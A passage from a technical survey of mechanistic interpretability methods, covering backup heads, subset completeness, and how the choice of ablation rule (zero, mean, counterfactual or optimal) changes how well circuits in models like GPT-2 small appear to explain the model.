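Before the ablation, four of these eight heads closely resembled Name Movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that dropout might have caused this redundancy. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

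Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover. In their version of the experiment, ablating the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was keeping performance up, they ablated the Name Movers again but froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of what the backup heads had added, so other components probably compensated too.

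### What a sufficient circuit can leave out

Complement ablation cannot show that the backup heads matter, because it leaves the Name Movers working and the backup heads have nothing to replace. This is how the naive circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup heads, could come within 0.1 of the full model's score even though, unlike the full model, it cannot do the task without its Name Movers.

Circuit ablation may miss the backup heads as well. Half of them closely resemble Name Movers, so the backup heads probably need the same signal from the S-Inhibition heads. The naive circuit includes the S-Inhibition heads, so ablating the whole circuit removes that signal. The backup heads remain active but lack the information needed to copy the right name, just as q was useless in the four-edge model once s was gone.

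Leaving out heads that normally contribute little could be reasonable if the circuit is meant to explain how the intact model arrives at "Mary". But anyone who uses the circuit to predict what happens when parts of the model fail, or when people remove them, will get the wrong answer without those heads.

### Testing subsets of the circuit

Wang and colleagues introduced subset completeness to catch omissions like this. They measured it with an incompleteness score, which should be small for every subset K of the circuit C:

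incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Circuit ablation is the case in which K is the whole circuit. It is enough to reveal a missing path that works independently of the circuit, but revealing the backup heads requires a smaller K, such as the three Name Movers, so that the S-Inhibition heads still send their signal.

A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways:

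- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the Name Movers.
- They ran a greedy search ten times, building K head by head to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

The 26-head circuit had low scores on the random subsets and on the classes, but the greedy search found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference. (The circuit also retains 87% of the model's performance, but this is a coincidence.) With the highest-scoring subset removed from both, the circuit and the model differed almost as much as the intact model differs from one with no preference between the names. The subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say why those combinations mattered.

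The naive circuit's incompleteness was easier to show. When K was a random subset or a whole class, the model kept much more of its performance than the naive circuit did. But when the greedy search chose K, both circuits did about equally badly, so the evidence that the larger circuit is more complete comes from the random subsets and whole classes. A worst-case search can find a large gap in almost any incomplete circuit, which makes it good at detecting incompleteness but poor at ranking incomplete circuits.

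### Why minimality does not help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability results are unreliable because the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and it proves this for a very small model.

The model's input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. There are four possible circuits: neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

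Under complement ablation, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model perfectly, and only the empty circuit fails. Choosing the smallest circuit, a common way to break such ties, rules out {A, B}, the only one that contains everything the model uses, and still leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them.

Setting one component at a time to a fixed value distinguishes the tied circuits. The researcher makes the same change in the model and in each circuit. Changing a component outside a circuit has no effect on that circuit, because the component is already ablated.

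| Intervention | Model's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the model in every row. The second row is the circuit ablation of {A}, so in this model the standard test would also have ruled out {A}. The last two rows provide information that neither standard test does. When X is 0, setting A to 1 adds a signal that was absent. The model responds but {B} does not, so {B} lacks a component the model can use.

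The proof depends on knowing where to intervene. In a large network, a component may be redundant on some prompts and not on others, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that separate the pathways as an open problem. Until researchers have such interventions, it recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence. Here, that means reporting that either pathway is enough.

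### Two circuits that both pass

Ties like this also occur in trained language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that do the indirect object task. They used DiscoGP's training objective, which rewards a small circuit that does the task alone and whose complement fails at it. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

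| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing gives 50%, so both circuits pass both tests. But they share only 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would.

The complement of the first circuit contains 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, or 93%, but cannot do the task. Either the second circuit cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the thousands of other live edges interfere with it. In both cases, circuit ablation does not reveal that a second circuit exists. The search also makes this outcome more likely, because it selects circuits whose complements fail.

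Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits for the task, and the more they found, the fewer edges all of them had in common. One circuit had only three edges. When they excluded any one of those three from the search, they still found good circuits, so none of the three is necessary.

They argue that this differs from the backup heads because the circuits coexist in normal operation rather than becoming active only after an ablation. The experiments show only that the model contains many sets of edges that can do the task, not that it uses them all on an ordinary prompt. Each circuit ran with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, and the search had chosen the remaining edges to get the right answer under those conditions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions some evidence of pathways that do run side by side, from work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer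 simultaneously.

### Telling AND from OR

A network can build an OR gate using ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1. Conmy and colleagues put an OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads, and none of the three search methods they tried found both of the gate's inputs.

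Ablation alone gives an ambiguous result here. If removing an input does no harm, it may be irrelevant or it may have a substitute. Restoring its clean value in a corrupted run distinguishes between these. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the AND and OR cases, and the same reasoning extends to the others:

| Arrangement of two inputs | Ablating one in a clean run | Restoring one in a corrupted run |
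|---|---|---|
| AND | Destroys the output | Has no effect |
| OR | Has no effect | Brings the output back |
| ADDER | Reduces the output | Brings back part of the output |
| Input is irrelevant | Has no effect | Has no effect |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this to sort edges. It finds one circuit by removing signal and another of the same size by restoring it. Edges only in the first circuit belong to AND gates, edges only in the second belong to OR gates, and edges in both belong to ADDER gates.

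To check the labels, the researchers removed one or two edges leading into the same node of GPT-2 small and measured how much the output probabilities changed on the indirect object task. The results matched what the labels predict. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges had a considerably larger effect than removing one.

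They also compared the edges with the head classes of Wang and colleagues. Almost all the edges into an OR gate came from heads of the same class, while AND gates usually combined different classes. This fits the account of backup heads, in which similar heads can replace each other but every stage of the process has to work.

Recording both inputs to an OR gate also makes the search less arbitrary. The researchers ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For greedy circuits of 1,000 edges on the indirect object task, adding the restoring step reduced the average disagreement by about 22 edges. For a method that learns which edges to keep, it reduced the disagreement by about 90 edges.

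The sorting can mislabel edges and gates. If the first circuit is much larger than the second, many ADDER edges will appear only in the first and get the label AND. An XOR gate would be mislabelled as an ADDER, because changing either of its inputs changes its output, whether the researcher removes signal or restores it. The counts of each gate also depend on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three, while the learned method found far more ADDER edges, so these counts do not measure how much redundancy GPT-2 has.

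### Finding a backup by disabling what it replaces

A more direct way to find the backup for a particular component is to disable that component and see what becomes important. Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the Name Movers already ablated. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grew:

score of head u = effect of ablating u without the Name Movers − effect of ablating u with them

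The effect measures how far the model's output probabilities move. Subtracting matters because a head that is important in both conditions is not a backup. The researchers prove that the intact model may not contain the information needed to find a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation and gradient, and the same lack of effect when ablated alone.

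The researchers tested the ranking against the eight documented backup heads. Given a random backup head and a random other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model and 50% for guessing. The result also depended on which heads were disabled. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

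Adding the top eight heads also made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues measured how differently the circuit and the model responded to losing the Name Movers, which is a version of subset completeness for a single K. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backup heads and 0.24 after adding the eight heads. With eight random heads instead, the gap was 0.50.

The evidence is weaker for other circuits. On other groups of heads and prompts, the ranking agreed in 11 of 12 cases with a separate measure of which heads compensated, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models tested, adding the selected heads to circuits for repeating a sequence helped more than adding random heads, but in only five did it help more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. The method also needs a researcher to specify which components to disable first.

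### Training the model to be less redundant

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar changes the model instead of mapping its redundancy. The procedure trains a model to do one task through fewer and fewer edges:

1. Start with every edge live. Leave the original weights fixed and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change.
2. Rank the live edges with EAP-IG.
3. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%, so that they carry values from a corrupted prompt.
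4. Train the adapter until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities as well as they can.
5. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task is within five percentage points of its starting value and the model is at most 5% worse at predicting other text. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

Step 4 uses the original model's probabilities as the target, rather than the right answers, to discourage the adapter from learning a new way to do the task. Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits of comparable accuracy. Without adapter training, the same procedure gave circuits 7.4 times larger than with it, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model.

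Senthil Kumar then ablated each condensed circuit while keeping everything else live, and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random edges. A separate test switched off the circuit's edges one at a time and counted those whose loss lowered accuracy by at least five points. These are the medians for each task:

| Task | Intact accuracy | Circuit ablated | Random edges ablated | Edges that matter alone, condensed circuit | Edges that matter alone, ordinary circuit |
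|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 99% | 52% | 98% | 15% | 0% |
| Verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% | 4% | 0% |
| Repeated sequence | 100% | 0% | 96% | 12% | 0% |
| Docstring | 100% | 0% | 97% | 3% | 0% |

Guessing gives 50% on the first two tasks, so ablating the circuit left the model no better than chance at identifying indirect objects and more likely to choose the wrong verb than the right one.

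The last two columns show that training made individual edges matter more, although most could still be removed without much harm. In circuits of eight edges or fewer, typically every edge mattered on its own, while in the largest docstring circuit none did.

Removing edges in pairs gave further evidence that less redundancy remained in the condensed circuits. According to Gong and colleagues, ablating the Name Movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each group alone, because each group compensates when the other is removed. But in 87% of the strong interactions in the condensed circuits, removing two edges together did less damage than the sum of removing each alone. Edges in series behave this way because cutting a path a second time adds little damage.

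The condensed circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small still included all three Name Movers and five of the eight backups, while an ordinary circuit of equal accuracy included seven backups. The condensed circuits describe the adapted models, which chose the same answer as the originals on about 96.5% of test prompts. They are evidence about what a less redundant version of a model looks like, but they do not show that the original lacks the other paths.

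### Can one edge destroy performance?

The argument against circuit ablation assumed that the model has an essential edge. This seems plausible in the smallest condensed circuits, although losing five points of accuracy is much less than losing the ability to do the task. In ordinary circuits, most edges can be removed individually without losing even five points.

The median of 0% does not rule out a few essential edges. For larger circuits, Senthil Kumar estimated the share from a sample of 120 edges. If one edge in a 416-edge circuit is essential, a sample of that size will miss it 71% of the time. Conversely, a part that looks essential when removed alone may not be. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, for example, removing more components restored the output.

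Individual neurons provide some evidence that a single component can be decisive. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

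With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. In eight of the 28 cases, replacing a single neuron was enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 cases, there were two groups with no neurons in common, and replacing either one changed the answer. A researcher who found one group could show that disrupting it changes the answer, but would have no reason to suspect that the other existed. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

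Redundancy therefore weakens the premise, but most of the argument still holds. In a model with backups, a mostly wrong circuit usually cannot pass circuit ablation just by including one correct edge. A small fragment can still pass if ablating it cuts every working path somewhere, as ablating the 20 edges in the animacy study did.

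## How much does the result depend on how the complement is ablated?

Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small has 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total. Circuit ablation replaces the values on those edges, while complement ablation replaces the values on the other 31,491. In complement ablation, almost everything the circuit's components receive therefore comes from values the researchers chose. A good circuit can fail the test because those values are misleading, and a poor circuit can pass because they supply information it lacks.

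Circuit ablation is less exposed to this problem, partly because a circuit passes the test when ablating it damages performance, and a misleading replacement value only adds to the damage. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and continues the pattern. The researchers ablated the attention heads that add the extra one, using zeros, averages over ordinary sums, and values matched to each prompt. With all three, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and accuracy at ordinary addition rose to 100%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reached the same conclusions with means as with zeros.

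The choice of replacement can still matter when researchers ablate a single head. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, and checked how often a backup head ranked above another head. This happened 60% of the time with zero ablation and 75% with mean ablation. With their own method, it happened 94% to 97% of the time across four kinds of replacement.

### One circuit, many scores

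In 2024, Miller and colleagues published the first systematic evidence of how much the result of complement ablation depends on these choices. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination. They also varied the ablation method on the indirect object circuit, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
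|---|---|---|---|
| Parts ablated | Heads | Edges | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replacement values | Averages over sentences with three unrelated names | Values from one such sentence | Lower, though the difference was not significant for edges |
| Token positions | Only those named in the circuit count as part of it | No distinction between positions | Lower |
| Sentences in each average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
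| Order of calculation | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. If Wang and colleagues had gotten results like these, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

The first row poses the biggest problem for the original result, which was a claim about edges. Ablating whole heads leaves extra edges active between the heads in the circuit. The circuit scored 87% with those edges and overshot the model without them. In the copying study, extra edges raised the score, so they can change it in either direction.

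The number of sentences in the average probably matters because an average over few sentences still favours the names that happen to appear in them, and averaging over more sentences cancels out this bias.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because dividing first gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

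The same calculation explains some extreme results. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit has recovered 30,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without the outliers, the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

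Two other circuits were just as sensitive. For the docstring circuit, ablating edges gave a much better score with means than with counterfactual values. Distinguishing between token positions lowered the docstring circuit's scores, although it had raised those of the indirect object circuit. This suggests that the docstring circuit's heads are important at positions the published circuit leaves out.

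The other circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with means left accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Ablating it with counterfactual values reduced accuracy to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the replacement values carried that athlete's answer. With its complement ablated, the circuit also scored 0% with counterfactual values, but did far better with means. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of value. The original researchers only wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not the whole mechanism, so the circuit's 0% does not refute their claim.

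### The model's mistakes

An average score can also hide whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested this on the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. With means as replacement values, Wang and colleagues' circuit had a retained performance, P, of 0.956. It agreed with the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15% of those the model got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the right name in the other 85%.

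With counterfactual values, the circuit reproduced 41% of the errors, but its agreement on the model's correct answers fell to 91%. Some of the reproduced errors may therefore come from a general loss of accuracy rather than from whatever caused the model to choose the wrong name.

Restoring omitted heads worked better. The researchers added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit, chosen to reproduce GPT-2's errors while preserving its correct answers. On new sentences, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced that information with its value for "snack", the extended circuit chose the right name again in 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors it had newly reproduced. The original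 circuit was close to sufficient for choosing the right name, but not for reproducing GPT-2's behavior.

### An edge that is in the circuit under only one rule

Miller and colleagues also used a tiny model to show that the right circuit can depend on the ablation. The model was compiled with Tracr from a program that reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "y x z x w", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

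Only four nodes matter: the input, one MLP block, one attention head and the output. The MLP block marks every x, and the head averages the marks up to the current position. The head selects which letters to include using their positions, which it gets along an edge directly from the input. It uses nothing else that this edge carries.

| Replacement value on the edge | What reaches the head | Effect on the output | Is the edge in the circuit? |
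|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | No positions | The model fails | Yes |
| Value from the string "z w w y x" | The same positions | None | No |

The two strings have different letters in the same positions. Counterfactual ablation therefore leaves the position information intact, so a circuit can pass the test without this edge.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to grade three methods of finding circuits. They took the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the methods searched with counterfactual values or approximations to them. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues regraded them against the circuit needed under counterfactual ablation, and adapted two of them to choose edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered this second circuit perfectly.

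### Sufficient given what?

A circuit is therefore sufficient only relative to what the ablation leaves constant. For the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing the complement's activations with zeros if the circuit is supposed to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and with means over sentences from the task if it only has to choose which name.

The result of mean ablation depends on which data the mean is taken over. Gao and colleagues averaged over general training data, and argue that this produces more complete circuits than counterfactual ablation. For example, a component might respond to the sentence's template. Its value would vary across pairs of prompts but be the same for both prompts in a pair, so swapping values within pairs would never reveal that the task depended on it. Averaging over general text removes this information. They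 also found that circuits had a much harder time passing an even stricter test, which draws values from the training data instead of using their average.

Leaving some token positions untouched also supplies background. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. Most proteins start with methionine, and the model usually predicts methionine when the first amino acid is hidden. When they set values to zero only at the hidden position, the core of the smallest working circuit was two attention heads, one in the first layer and one in the sixth. When they set values to zero at every position, the smallest circuit usually consisted of the attention in the sixth layer and three earlier MLP blocks.

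The head in the sixth layer reads from a marker at the start of the sequence. In the first experiment, the full model still processed that marker, so the circuit did not need to include the MLP blocks that prepare it. The stricter test showed that the circuit depends on those blocks.

When a circuit fails under a new ablation rule, the reason is not always clear. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit with 141 edges, 0.43% of the model's total, that scored 0.95 when the replacement values came from carefully matched prompts but did poorly when they were zeros or dataset averages. The matched prompts may have supplied background that the circuit needed, or the zeros and averages may have been too unlike anything the model normally processes.

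### Deletion and spoofing

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a value can harm the model's performance. *Deletion* removes information that the model would have used. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or create a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training.

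For example, suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own correct answer, and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without information from that component, the classifier could sensibly give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) on Li and Janson's measure. But if the component carries the value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer with certainty, and the loss is infinite. The extra loss does not mean the component was more important. The drop from 33% to 0% in the sports experiment has the same explanation.

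One remedy is to train a model with dropout, so that it learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson point out that this changes the model under study and encourages redundancy, which makes circuits harder to isolate.

They instead look for the replacement that does the least harm. *Optimal ablation* replaces a component A with a constant a*, the same for every prompt:

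a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here X is a random prompt from the task, M(X) is the model's normal output, and M_A(X, a) is its output with A fixed at a. The loss L measures how far the altered output probabilities are from the normal ones. To find a*, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it step by step to lower the loss.

No other ablation whose values are independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. To prove this, let g(a) be the expected loss with A fixed at a, and let V be the replacement value under some other method. V is always zero in zero ablation, always the mean in mean ablation, and random in resample ablation, which Li and Janson define as taking the value from an unrelated prompt for the same task. Since V is independent of X, the expected loss on the occasions when V equals a is simply g(a). Averaging over all values of V gives:

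expected loss = E[g(V)] ≥ minₐ g(a) = g(a*)

The inequality holds because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because a value from a matched prompt can carry useful information about the original prompt.

A constant carries no information about the prompt, so optimal ablation deletes as much information as zero, mean or resample ablation. Li and Janson conclude that any additional loss under those methods comes from spoofing. They tested every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% under mean ablation and 18% under resample ablation. By this measure, most of the loss under the older methods came from spoofing rather than deletion. Optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing, because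 a component may have no value that is neutral for the rest of the model.

### Circuits with fitted constants

Li and Janson then searched for the best indirect object circuits under each ablation rule. With 1,000 edges, the circuits for optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those for counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than those for mean ablation and 88% lower than those for resample ablation. The search chose a different circuit for each rule, so these figures measure how well a circuit of that size can do under each rule, not how much a particular circuit's score would change if the rule changed.

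Resampling did so badly partly because the sentences follow different templates. A value computed at the word "store" may end up where the original sentence has "gave". In the greater-than task, which has only one template, resampling did much less harm.

Counterfactual ablation avoids this mismatch only if the two prompts line up word for word, which is difficult for some tasks. To study the effect of "not", for example, a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of", but the extra word shifts the position of every word after it. Optimal ablation avoids this problem because it doesn't need matched prompts.

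The weakness of fitting the ablation constants is that it might repair a bad circuit. Li and Janson fitted one constant vector for each component and used it at every token position after the first, which gives roughly 19,000 adjustable numbers in GPT-2 small. With enough adjustable numbers, fitting them could resemble training the model to do the task.

Li and Janson reply that constants cannot carry information about the prompt or add any new processing to the model. They also compared circuits found by their search with random circuits of similar size, from 400 to 500 edges. These are the losses on the indirect object task:

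| Ablation | Random circuits | Circuit found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Resample | 6.53 | 1.78 |

The random circuits had lower loss with fitted constants than under any other ablation rule, but their loss was still about 15 times that of the chosen circuit. For this comparison, Li and Janson fitted the constants for only 200 rounds instead of the usual 10,000. A smaller check suggested that more fitting would not have helped the random circuits much.

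This is good evidence that constants cannot produce the behaviour from unrelated parts, but weaker evidence about a nearly correct circuit, where a few well-chosen constants might make up for a missing part. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation could also activate mechanisms the model does not normally use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads for this task, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

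Wang and colleagues' circuit did comparatively well under the new rule. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss, whereas under the other rules, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% lower loss. Li and Janson infer that spoofing had inflated the published circuit's loss under the older rules. But the gap would also have narrowed if the constants were compensating for parts the circuit lacks.

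Optimal ablation also leaves a background. Researchers fit its constants on prompts from the task, so the constants can supply any information that all the prompts share, including that the next word should be a name.

### What researchers do now

Recent studies differ in the values they use to ablate the complement. Arora and colleagues use means, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) use counterfactual values in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

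*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives the most direct evidence of how the ablation method affects the result, because it scores the same circuits under three ablation rules. The indirect object circuit of Wang and colleagues had a P of 0.956 with means, 0.644 with counterfactual values and 0.906 with optimal ablation. Optimal ablation's lower score than mean ablation does not contradict the proof, because its constants minimise the change in the model's whole output, while P measures only the logit difference. The means also varied with the sentence template and token position, unlike the constants.

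The rule can even decide which circuit looks best. These are the values of P for four docstring circuits:

| Circuit | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Greedy search, 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Greedy search, 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The best circuit, meaning the one closest to 1, depends on how the complement is ablated. It is the 52-edge circuit with means, the 129-edge circuit with counterfactual values, and the hand-made circuit with optimal ablation.

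*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports both how much performance is recovered by patching and how much remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced with zeros. On the indirect object task, one search method scored a perfect 1.000 on the first measure and 0.217 on the second. Another scored 1.000 on the second, although none of its top heads were in the published circuit.

Even the term "optimal ablation" can cover different procedures, so it doesn't fully describe either of the following experiments. Li and Janson fit all the constants for a given circuit together, so that the circuit's output stays close to the model's. For the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues fit each component's constant separately to predict the text in the task dataset, and then use those constants while searching for a circuit.

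Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* adds that they should report the circuit's size and the number of prompts the model gets right and wrong. Together, the experiments suggest reporting at least the following:

- **Parts:** whether the test ablates edges or whole components, at which token positions, and which parts stay live throughout.
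- **Replacement values:** the kind of value, the prompts it comes from and how many there are. For fitted constants, this includes the loss and whether positions or components share a constant.
- **Baseline:** the score of the fully ablated model under the same rule. A raw accuracy of 33% on the sports task is no better than this baseline with means, but well above it with counterfactual values.
- **Score:** the measure, the order of averaging and the spread between prompts.
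- **Search:** the replacement rule used to find the circuit, if it differs from the one used to test it.

The choice of prompts needs the same care. Rai and colleagues gave a model lists of objects and the boxes they were in, then asked what one box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a P of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

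Researchers can also repeat the test under a second ablation rule. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes an "operator audit", which measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes when researchers remove the heads' output or patch it in either direction. For complement ablation, the most useful second rule leaves a different background. In the letter-counting model, switching from counterfactual values to zeros would show that a circuit without the position edge relies on the ablation to supply the positions.
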